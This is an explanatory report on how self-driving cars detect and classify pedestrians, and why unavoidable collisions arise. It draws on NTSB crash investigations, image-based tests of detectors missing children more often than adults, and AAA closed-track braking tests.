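# Object recognition failures in self-driving cars and the choice between unavoidable collisions

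## How a self-driving car detects, labels and avoids objects

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a person, using cameras and other sensors. The public has been able to buy rides in driverless taxis since 2020, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The software has to detect and avoid the people and objects around the car, and it sometimes fails to do so.

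Discussions of these failures often return to a case in which a car can no longer stop and must hit either a child or a tree. The case raises two separate questions, which people tend to merge: whether the software can tell the child from the tree, and whether it would choose as a person would. Software could distinguish children from trees without error and still have no rule for choosing between them, or it could have an excellent rule but apply it to a child it had labelled as a post. Philosophers have long argued about the choice, mostly through the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. But any choice the car makes depends on what its software has already identified in the scene.

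### From sensor data to a planned path

Suppose a child steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. A camera captures her in colour and fine detail, and its images also let the car read signs and traffic lights. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to plot points in space, which together form a three-dimensional outline of her. Radar works similarly with radio waves but also measures speed, and rain, fog and dust affect it far less than they affect a camera. Waymo (2026) explains that the short-range lidars in its sixth-generation hardware let the software attach accurate distances to camera images, which matters most close to pedestrians and opening car doors. Not every company uses all three sensors. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) notes that Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.

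In 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed public account of how the car's system detected, labeled and avoided objects. The system is old, and Uber changed parts of it after the crash, but the order of its steps is still the textbook one.

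First, the perception system, a part of the car's software, turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. It detects a child, for example, by picking her out of the background, and assigns her to a class. Uber's software had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which meant unknown.

A label usually carries a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards any detection that scores below a threshold. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran five image detectors on stop signs and discarded every detection under 0.20. They add that the right threshold depends on the manoeuvre and the speed. If the threshold is too high, the software can discard a correct detection of a child, and if it is too low, the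 car can brake for things that aren't there. Using a threshold also assumes that the scores are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the software is right.

A single detection gives little more than an object's position. The software links detections over time, a step called tracking, to work out the object's heading and speed, then predicts where it will go. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that she would cross the road only by using her observed movement, and only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

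Finally, software called the planner chooses the car's path and speed. If the child's predicted path crosses the car's, the planner slows the car or shifts it sideways, and a control layer turns the new plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole sequence then repeats with new data.

### When no label need exist

Many developers have moved from this chain of separate parts to end-to-end systems. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe such a system as one neural network, trained as a single piece, that turns raw sensor data into steering angles and acceleration commands. They treat version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, from 2024, in which a network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code, as the turning point. Training an end-to-end system starts with imitation, as the network learns to predict how human drivers used the wheel and pedals. A second stage, often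 in simulation, rewards the network for safer outcomes in rare situations.

In its purest form, an end-to-end driving network need not have a category for "child". *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of a network that turns a camera image, the car's own measurements and a navigation command directly into an action. Engineers can test whether the car responds differently to a child and a tree, but they have no list of labelled objects to check. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, calls networks of this kind opaque.

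The same survey also criticises the older design, in which a perception error passes to the planner and spoils the plan. A subtler problem is that a planner given only a box marked "pedestrian" has no information about which way the child is facing, even if the camera captured it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the handover between modules discards information the sensors had captured. They also find that "end-to-end" has become a very loose term, and that many systems described this way keep internal representations of objects or occupied space.

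In Waymo's cars, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into explicit objects and learned numerical descriptions of them. A second, slower component interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path, and training signals run back through the whole network. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that some numbers in the learned descriptions would distinguish a fire truck from a tree trunk, while others might record the position of a pedestrian's head and limbs. The newsletter inferred this from an earlier Waymo research paper because the company has not published the details.

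Waymo's system lists the objects it detects, so engineers can check whether a child, for example, was on the list. Waymo has a commercial interest in calling its rivals' networks black boxes, though, and according to Understanding AI, both sides exaggerate the difference between their systems. Wayve advertises a single network, but its own diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system".

Nebot and Berrio Perez note that training data has few examples of rare events and that human responses to them may be inconsistent. Very few drivers have been filmed choosing between the child and the tree, so whatever a network trained by imitation does there is a by-product of its training, and quite possibly nobody wrote the choice down.

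### Three ways to get it wrong

A **missed detection** happens when the perception system does not report an object that is present. The planner then computes the car's path as if the road were clear.

In a **misclassification**, the perception system gives an object the wrong label. How much this matters depends on how the rest of the software uses labels. Uber's 2018 software treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A child labelled "other" who was walking towards the lane would not have counted as an obstacle until she entered it. Each time an object's label changed, the software also disregarded its earlier positions when predicting its path, so it treated a person whose label kept changing as if they had just appeared each time.

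**Wrong handling** occurs when the perception system gets everything right but the car responds badly. For example, if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or more abruptly than the design allowed, Uber's software waited one second before braking, to guard against false alarms. If its permitted braking could no longer prevent the impact after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not use its maximum permitted braking for mitigation, the engineering term for making an impact less severe. Better object recognition would not have fixed this problem, but Uber did so after the crash by changing the braking rule.

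Fog, low sun and partly hidden objects make perception errors more likely, but these errors do not always cause a crash, because a planner can avoid an obstacle without knowing its class. If lidar detects something solid and a metre tall in the lane, that is enough reason for the planner not to drive there, whether the object is a child or a tree. A car whose software mistakes a standing child for a small tree will therefore usually still avoid the child.

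An object's class helps the software predict its movement, since a child may run into the road but a tree will stay where it is. Vassilev and colleagues warn that software which confuses a pedestrian with a stationary object may choose an unsuitable manoeuvre, with possibly catastrophic results. Class also matters when a planner compares possible collisions. The planner needs a harm weight, a number for how bad it would be to hit a given object, and has to derive it from the label or a substitute for the label. Harm weights have little effect while a clear path exists, but they can determine the outcome once none remains, when the software has very little time to correct a wrong label.

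### Why some collisions are unavoidable

Some collisions happen even when the software makes no mistake. For example, a child runs out from behind a parked van, 10 m in front of the car. The van hid her from the sensors until that moment (this is called occlusion), so the system could not have detected her earlier. It reacts in 0.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on dry asphalt.

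During the reaction time the car keeps its speed *v* and covers a distance of 0.5*v*. Only the rest of the 10 m is left for braking. If *d* is that remaining distance and *a* the deceleration, then

impact speed² = *v*² − 2*ad*

| Speed when the child appears | Distance covered before braking | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 4.5 m | 5.5 m | about 3.5 mph |
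| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 4.4 m | about 18 mph |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 3.3 m | about 26 mph |

An extra 10 mph on the approach adds more than 22 mph at impact, because the faster car covers more of the gap before its brakes take effect and then loses less speed per metre of braking. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the faster car hits the child with roughly fifty times as much energy.

Half a second is also faster than the average reaction times Vassilev and colleagues cite for automated cars on Californian roads, which are 0.82 to 0.93 s. For human drivers they cite 0.5 to 2 s. At 0.9 s, the 20 mph car hits the child at about 16 mph, and the 30 mph car reaches her before it begins to brake. Rain increases the stopping distance. Their formula gives about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet for a driver who takes one second to react at 30 mph.

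Swerving would not prevent the collision either. At 30 mph the car covers the last 3.3 m in a quarter of a second, and turning at the same 7 m/s² would move it sideways by only about 20 cm. The NTSB records a police finding that the Tempe car could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², but even braking that hard would leave an impact at nearly 25 mph. The collision is unavoidable in the strict sense that no braking or steering within the car's physical limits prevents every impact.

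At 20 mph, braking at 0.92 g would stop the car short of the child. A perfect swerve could move it up to 1.3 m sideways, which might be enough to miss her and might be enough to reach the tree. But tyres share their grip between braking and turning, so a car that swerves this hard barely slows. The options would then be hitting the child at 3.5 mph or the tree at nearly 20 mph, which is quite different from the dilemma as people usually pose it. A forced-choice collision, in which the car cannot avoid every impact but can still select what it hits, requires a fairly narrow combination of speed, distance and free space.

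A crash similar to the worked example happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). In a statement included in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that the child came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child had minor injuries. Waymo added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

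That comparison begins when the child appears. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, also considered the conditions beforehand. When it opened its investigation, it noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* reports that the regulator wanted to know whether the car had been appropriately cautious, including whether 17 mph was a responsible speed to begin with.

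### Who watches the road, and what "human-like" means

The Santa Monica car was running an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions, without a human driver watching the road. Driver assistance brakes or steers, but a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. The standards body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5, on which driver assistance covers levels 1 and 2 and automated driving starts at level 3.

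How much of the driving a car does is a poor guide to whether it is self-driving or only has driver assistance. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as able to do all of the driving on a journey, but it is driver assistance because the person in the driver's seat must monitor it throughout and take over at once if it errs. If the software misses a child, the driver is supposed to catch the mistake, so the system's crash record measures the software and the driver together. In a Waymo car with no one at the wheel, the software has to brake for the child by itself.

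"Choosing as a person would" is also ambiguous. It can mean doing what people say should be done when they have time to think about the child and the tree, what drivers do in an emergency with perhaps a second to act, or what the law expects of a careful driver. A car could meet one of these standards and fail another. Waymo's 14 mph figure fits the second sense, because it estimates how an attentive driver would have reacted once the child was in view. NHTSA's question is closer to the legal sense, which also covers driving in the minutes before the emergency. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time slows down before anyone runs out, and from 15 mph the car in the worked example stops more than 3 m short of the child.

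## Tests on recorded images: what detectors miss or mislabel, and why

Researchers can test whether software recognises a child without putting it in a car. They run a detector on street photographs in which human annotators have already drawn a box around every pedestrian. The detector draws its own boxes and a program compares the two sets. The usual measure of agreement is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a pedestrian normally counts as found if that figure reaches 0.5. Everyone else counts as missed:

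miss rate = missed people / (found people + missed people)

Tests like this are cheap and easy to repeat, and a single one can cover more than a hundred thousand pedestrians. They measure only how well a detector turns a single picture into a set of labelled boxes. No planner acts on those boxes, so a missed pedestrian in a photograph does not show that a car would hit someone.

### Small, distant and half-hidden people

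A person's height in pixels in an image is *fH*/*D*, where *H* is their real height, *D* is their distance from the camera and *f* is a constant that depends on the camera. Doubling a child's distance halves their height in the image and quarters the number of pixels they cover.

*Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of road images from sensors made by the infrared company Lynred, cites US rules under which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian at least 50 m away to brake in time. At that distance, a child about 1 m tall is 16.5 pixels high on one of the company's sensors and 23.3 on another. By the same proportion, an adult 1.75 m tall is about 29 pixels high on the first sensor. A child 16 pixels high is perhaps 6 pixels wide, so the detector has about a hundred pixels with which to tell the child from a litter bin. In both of the datasets the paper compares, more than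 35% of the annotated people are 29 pixels tall or less.

Occlusion removes pixels as well, and it matters which ones. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The annotations mark 17 points on each body, such as ankles, wrists and eyes, and record whether each point is visible. The authors compared people who had a given point hidden with people who had it in view. Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average. For a wrist, elbow or shoulder the increase was 12 points, and for the eyes, ears or nose it was under 5. (Someone with a hidden ankle usually has a hidden knee as well, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any single joint.)

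Parked cars hide a pedestrian's lower body, which detectors seem to need most. A bonnet 1 m high covers an adult to the waist and a small child completely.

Some of the 21 points may come from the scoring rule, though. If the annotator's box covers a pedestrian's whole body, including the half behind a car, and the detector's box covers only the visible half, the overlap is about 0.5, so a slightly loose box is scored as a miss. That box would still have been good enough for a planner. This might partly explain why training a general-purpose detector further on a pedestrian dataset reduced the occlusion penalty. The detector could have learned where annotators draw their boxes.

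Posture had smaller effects. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6 points higher than for people facing away. This matters because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. Pedestrians standing with their legs together, as people do while waiting at a kerb, had a miss rate 7 points higher than people in mid-stride. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, all these differences kept the same direction, so small size in the image does not account for them.

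### Children and adults

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether detectors miss children more often than adults. The team, from King's College London, University College London and Peking University, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. The datasets didn't record age, so two annotators labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third person settled disagreements. The final labels covered 19,524 adults and 591 children.

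| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The gap averaged 20 points and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The averages mix good detectors with poor ones, so I would give them less weight than most people who cite them do.

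The two detectors with the best overall performance missed one adult in twenty but one child in four. Their ratio of child to adult miss rates was the highest of the detectors tested.

The 2023 version of the paper reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.5 percentage points. This finding appeared in the paper's title and in news coverage, such as IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* (2023). The final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaced that result with a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, which is not statistically significant. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The age gap barely changed, from 19.7 points to 20.1.

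Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because of their size, and show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. That leaves open whether a detector would do equally well on a child and an adult of the same height in the image. To check whether the scarcity of children in the test had distorted the result, they discarded adults at random until a fifth remained, and the gap between the miss rates for children and adults held. But the adult miss rate shouldn't depend much on how many adults are in the test, so this check was unlikely to change the gap. It also has no bearing on how many children were in the training images. If the problem is size, a sharper camera would help, but if the detectors were trained on too few children, developers need more pictures of children. Either way, at any given distance a child is smaller than an adult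 and the detector is more likely to miss her.

The test also left out the hardest cases, such as small, distant or half-hidden children, because it covered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded. On the first Lynred sensor, a 1 m tall child does not reach 50 pixels until she is about 17 m away, but a car needs 26 m to stop from 30 mph on dry asphalt. Street cameras with more pixels would show her at that height from farther away.

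These results are also getting old, since the newest of the eight detectors, YOLOX, dates from 2021. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested a 2025 detector, YOLOv12, but did not label age. For children they rely on earlier work, including a 2019 study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The corresponding ratio in the table above is 1.85. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which proposes a thermal detector for young pedestrians, notes that the standard datasets still have no age labels and often represent young people poorly, so anyone repeating the measurement on new images must first label the pedestrians by hand. The finding that detectors miss children more often than adults seems well supported, but the current size of the gap is unknown.

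### Darkness, rain and rare classes

In the same study, the average miss rate for adults doubled at night, from 19% to 38%, and the rate for children rose from 41% to 63%. The 63% figure is rough because the night images contained only about 70 children.

The averages again combine very different results. Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, missed 4.5% of adults by day and 7.3% at night, while ALFNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 27% by day and 65% at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that ALFNet was trained on the CityPersons dataset, which Li and colleagues list as daytime only. Much of the apparent effect of darkness may therefore come from training, since ALFNet was trained on few or no images of pedestrians at night. Rain nearly doubled the miss rates of most of the specialised detectors on adults but barely affected the general-purpose ones.

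Vassilev and colleagues tested how light and weather affect detection, using stop signs instead of people, in a driving simulator and with a test vehicle. They checked whether their detectors' average confidence was above a threshold while the car still had room to stop. This is more useful than checking only whether the detectors recognised the sign, because recognising it 10 m too late helps very little. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most. Distance and occlusion also reduced it, and it fell further when obstructions and bad weather were combined.

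Objects can also be rare in training because they are rare on the road. Hammod's dissertation, *Determining Spatial Relevancy of Objects for Improved Development of Multi-Object Tracking* (2023), evaluates an experimental perception system at Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, on about eight hours of driving in Miami and Austin. Vehicles dominated the data, and the system correctly classified 98% of them, compared with 94% of pedestrians, 81% of cyclists, 71% of large vehicles and 65% of motorcyclists. Rarity probably doesn't fully explain these differences, because motorcyclists are also easy to confuse with cyclists.

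None of these tests reports how often a detector mistakes a person for a tree or a post, partly because many detectors have no label for either. The 80 categories of COCO, the image collection on which general-purpose detectors usually train, include fire hydrants and potted plants but no trees or lamp posts. A detector limited to these categories can't label a child as a tree, so if it fails to separate her from the background, the test records only a missed detection. If it mistakes a post for a child, the test records a false alarm. Published miss rates therefore include any children the detector took for part of a hedge, but don't count them separately.

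### How a detector can be confident and wrong

Suppose a detector must give every object one of four labels, and a child walks past in a cardboard robot costume. The network produces a raw score for each label, and many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the raw score for label *i*, and the sum runs over all the labels.

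| Label | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 4.0 | 91% |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 | 5% |
| Vehicle | 0.5 | 3% |
| Cyclist | 0.0 | 2% |

The software reports a post with 91% confidence, but the formula depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 6 from every score would give "post" −2 and "pedestrian" −5 but leave the probabilities the same. The 91% means that "post" fits much better than the other three labels, not that it fits well. An unfamiliar object that resembles nothing on the list can therefore still receive a very confident label.

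Other detectors score each label separately from 0 to 1, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. With the lower set of raw scores, "post" would get 0.12 and "pedestrian" less than 0.01. If the software discards everything below 0.20, the child disappears from the list of objects. The same weak evidence that causes a misclassification in one design causes a missed detection in the other. The missed detection could well be worse, since a planner will at least steer around a post.

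An extra label such as "other" lets the software avoid mislabeling an unfamiliar object, provided it has learned to use that label for things it has never seen. That is difficult to teach, because any object in the training examples is no longer unseen.

Calibration does not solve the problem either, because a detector's confidence can match its overall accuracy even if it is wrong about every unfamiliar object. For example, a detector might make 1,000 detections, each with 90% confidence. If 990 are of familiar objects and 900 of those are right, the detector is perfectly calibrated even if it is wrong about all ten unfamiliar objects.

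Vassilev and colleagues run several networks on the same image and treat a wide spread in their confidence as a sign of uncertainty. This should catch cases in which the networks fail differently, but all of them learned from the same dataset, COCO, and may well share the same gaps. Vassilev and colleagues consider unfamiliar objects an open research problem. They note that human drivers cope with most things they have never seen before, while the only known remedy for software is to train it on more situations, which can never cover them all. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, but training on them can also make real-world performance worse.

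### Choosing a threshold

Developers can make a detector miss fewer people by lowering the confidence threshold for accepting a detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured miss rates at four thresholds, and the table gives the results for four of their eight detectors.

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
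| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |

YOLOv12-X missed half of all pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.75 and one in eighteen at a threshold of zero. At the higher threshold, the network had therefore drawn a box in the right place for many of the pedestrians counted as missed, but the software discarded those boxes because their confidence scores were too low.

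The left-hand column makes every detector look better than it is, because at a threshold of zero even wild guesses count. A detector that covered the whole image in boxes would miss almost nobody. The study does not report false alarms, which are more common at a low threshold. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that reports one non-existent pedestrian in every thousand images does so 36 times an hour. If the car braked hard each time, the ride would be very unpleasant and the driver behind might hit it. Uber's one-second pause before hard braking was a poor response to the same problem.

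Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest thresholds, because it gave most real pedestrians high scores. Developers using a detector like that can choose a fairly strict threshold and still miss few pedestrians, while those using ALFNet would have to choose between false detections and missed pedestrians.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. These models learn from huge collections of pictures and text, so developers hope they will recognise a child in a robot costume even if no driving dataset contains one. They can also explain their answers, which a conventional detector cannot.

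In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) checked whether vision-language models base their answers about driving scenes on the image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about what is on the road, what it will do next and how the car should respond. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of degraded images (from causes such as fog, darkness, water on the lens and a failed camera), and no image.

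The models scored about as well with no image as with clean images. They produced plausible answers from the wording of the question and general knowledge of traffic. "Slow down and watch for pedestrians", for example, is a sensible reply at nearly any junction, whether or not there is a child in the road, and a grader that compares wording will give it credit.

Unbalanced answers made guessing even easier. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built their benchmark, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next movement. They resampled the questions to correct for this and removed many that nobody could answer from a single frame. The removal favoured questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer, which probably made the test slightly easier for that model. GPT-4o still made some odd mistakes, such as labelling one pedestrian as turning left because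 the person was moving towards the left of the picture. The models could often recognise that an image was damaged, but they mentioned it only when asked directly.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can recognize. The control, which tests the model without the picture, is still worth copying, because a high score is no evidence that a model used the picture if it scores as well without it.

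### Why average precision hides dangerous errors

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds, or one minus the miss rate. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for that class of object:

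AP = ∫ *P*(*R*) d*R*, for recall *R* from 0 to 1

Averaging over all the classes gives a single number for the whole detector, which is convenient for ranking. But that number summarises performance across all thresholds, while a car runs at one threshold at a time. A detector can also get worse at finding pedestrians and better at finding lorries without any change in its overall score. Within a class, every object counts the same, so missing a child in front of the bumper lowers the score as much as missing a pedestrian on the far pavement.

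Feifel, Franke and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from the carmaker Stellantis, argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) that the standard pedestrian measures make it hard to judge a detector for actual use. They sort detection errors into categories by rule, using images in which every pixel has a label, and then calculate a filtered miss rate. Engineers can then work on a particular kind of error instead of an average over all of them.

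*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) weights errors by danger. Each object gets a criticality *C* between 0 and 1, based on how soon it might collide with the car. A vehicle scores 0.82 at two seconds from impact and 0.18 at three seconds. A pedestrian scores 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they could cover in four seconds, about 5 to 6 m at walking pace. Each object also gets a severity *I* for how badly a collision would hurt someone. The penalty for missing an object is *C* × *I*, and the worst miss in a scene counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one.

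Suppose a six-year-old is walking 5 m from a car travelling at 50 km/h, and nine other road users are nowhere near the car's path. One detector misses only the child, and another misses only a car behind that is driving away. Both find nine of the ten road users, so both have a recall of 90%. If correct detections carry no penalty, the formula gives the detector that missed the child a score of about 0.51 and the other a score close to 1.

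The severity formula for pedestrians comes from a statistical model of real accidents, in which the chance of death or serious injury rises with the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. Assuming the formula takes speed in km/h, this chance at 50 km/h is 61% for a six-year-old and 91% for a seventy-year-old. Missing the older person therefore lowers the detector's score more, to about 0.28. Many people would choose weights that penalize missing the child more. At 30 km/h the child's chance of death or serious injury is still 16%, but the metric places anything under 50% in its lowest band, which the paper describes as no predicted harm to the person.

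Hammod took a simpler approach and dropped irrelevant objects from the evaluation. His filter calculates where the car and each object could go in the next few seconds, allowing for people who break the rules, and keeps only the objects that could reach the car's path. On average about 11% remained. Judged on these alone, the same software looked much better at some things:

| Class | Correctly classified, all objects | Correctly classified, relevant objects |
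|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclists | 65% | 82% |
| Large vehicles | 71% | 90% |
| Cyclists | 81% | 92% |
| Pedestrians | 94% | 92% |
| Vehicles | 98% | 98% |

This figure fell only for pedestrians. The software did slightly worse on pedestrians who could end up in front of the car than on pedestrians in general. The ordinary score did not show this, and it also understated how well the software did on motorcyclists.

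### From one picture to a whole car

A car on the road takes many pictures of the same child, and the detector's misses are not independent. If she is half-hidden behind a van in poor light, she will still be half-hidden a tenth of a second later, and the detector will probably fail again for the same reason. If a detector misses her in 20% of images and the car takes ten images a second, the chance of missing her for a full second is somewhere between one in ten million, if each miss were independent, and one in five, if the detector always missed her in either all ten images or none. A test on separate photographs cannot narrow that range.

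Hammod's data show that the Argo software, judged frame by frame, missed roughly 30% of the objects in plain view. Yet he reports that a car running the same software drove extensively on public roads without the safety driver ever having to take over. Most of the missed objects were presumably too far away to matter, and the tracking software could fill gaps between frames. He was a company insider, but his account of the road tests is still a good reason not to treat a miss rate as a crash rate.

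Many commercial cars also have sensors that these tests leave out, such as lidar, which can detect a child in the dark when a camera-based detector does not. The test results apply more directly to camera-only cars, though these too combine many frames from several cameras.

Outsiders can rarely test the software that companies use, so these studies tested detectors that researchers could download. IoT World Today said it was almost inevitable that carmakers build on the same open-source models and datasets as academics, but acknowledged that nobody could confirm this because the companies keep their software confidential. Li and colleagues have released their age labels, so a company could run its own detector on the images of those 591 children and publish the result.

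## Tests on closed tracks with child and adult dummies

Track tests measure whether a whole car stops for a person, which tests on photographs cannot do. Engineers drive a production car at a fixed speed towards a dummy that crosses its path. They do not brake, and they record whether the car warns them, whether it brakes and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy.

The dummy has to resemble a person to radar as well as to a camera. *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), by the American Automobile Association, a motoring organisation, describes the dummies used in its tests. The adult is 71 inches tall, and its skin, hair and clothes reflect infrared light roughly as a real person's would. Its legs swing as it moves because radar detects a range of speeds from a walking person's limbs. The child is 45 inches tall, to represent a typical seven-year-old. A low platform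 carries the dummy across the road, timed to reach the middle of the car's path just as the car arrives if the car doesn't slow down.

These tests mostly cover pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature that brakes if the driver has not reacted to someone in the road.

### Four saloons in 2019

AAA tested the 2019 models of the Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. The counts below combine the individual runs of all four cars.

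| Test | Speed | Runs | Dummy hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing, daylight | 20 mph | 20 | 12 |
| Child emerging between parked cars | 20 mph | 19 | 17 |
| Child emerging between parked cars | 30 mph | 10 | 10 |
| Two adults at the side of the lane | 20 mph | 20 | 16 |
| Adult crossing just after a right turn | 15 mph | 20 | 20 |
| Adult crossing, night, no street lighting | 25 mph | 16 | 16 |

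The totals combine very different results from the individual cars. In the daylight crossing at 20 mph, the Camry avoided the adult dummy in all five runs, while the Malibu and the Tesla hit it in all five. At 30 mph, the Camry neither warned nor braked in its only run. One of the Accord's two collisions in the 20 mph runs occurred at just 0.6 mph, but it counts the same as a full-speed collision in the totals.

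The child test was hard, but a car could physically stop in time. AAA puts the time between the child's appearance and the impact at 1.5 to 2 seconds. In 1.5 seconds, a car going 20 mph covers about 13 m, and firm braking at 7 m/s² stops it in under 6 m. That left the software more than 0.8 seconds to react at 20 mph and just over half a second at 30 mph. The Accord avoided the child twice at the lower speed. The Camry, which had a perfect record with the adult at that speed, gave no warning and did not brake in any of its four runs with the child.

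These results do not confirm the image tests' finding that cars are worse at detecting children, because AAA used the child dummy only between parked cars and never used the adult dummy there. The child's size, the parked cars or both could have affected the results. The Camry's manual warned that the system might not detect pedestrians who ran out from behind a vehicle, which suggests that the parked cars mattered. The child dummy also moved at 3.1 mph, the same speed as the adult dummy. AAA calls this a child's running speed, but a seven-year-old running into the road would probably be much faster and leave the car less time to respond.

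In some failures, the software had clearly detected something. When two adult dummies stood at the side of the lane, one partly in the car's path, the Tesla warned its driver in every run, on average more than four seconds before impact, but never braked. The Malibu warned of the crossing adult in all five runs at 20 mph, usually more than two seconds ahead, but did not brake meaningfully in any of them. Developers may have set a stricter threshold for braking than for a warning, since a false warning does less harm.

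After the right turn, no car braked in any run, and only the Malibu gave warnings. At night, none of the four cars warned or braked. AAA notes that the owner's manuals listed darkness among the conditions in which the systems might fail.

### Darkness and reflective clothing

These results are now mainly of historical interest. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the night test with newer versions of the same four models. The newer cars avoided the adult dummy in 12 of 20 runs, compared with none of 16 in 2019. The Camry avoided it in all five runs, the Tesla in four, the Accord in two and the Malibu in one.

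Part of the improvement may come from the driver. In the 2025 tests, the driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second of a warning, a step not in the published 2019 procedure. This made little difference to the Camry, which began braking about 13 m from the dummy. But the Tesla's automatic braking began 3.2 m away on average, and a car still doing 25 mph needs about 6 m to stop, even at the full 1 g these cars reached. The Tesla could avoid the dummy only because lifting off the accelerator had already slowed it.

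In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla's automatic braking did not operate. The car hit the dummy at about 16 mph in two of five runs and missed it by 14 to 22 cm in the other three. AAA attributes the misses to regenerative braking, the drag from an electric motor when the driver releases the accelerator. That drag peaked at 0.2 g, too little to stop the car in the distance available, so the dummy had presumably just walked clear.

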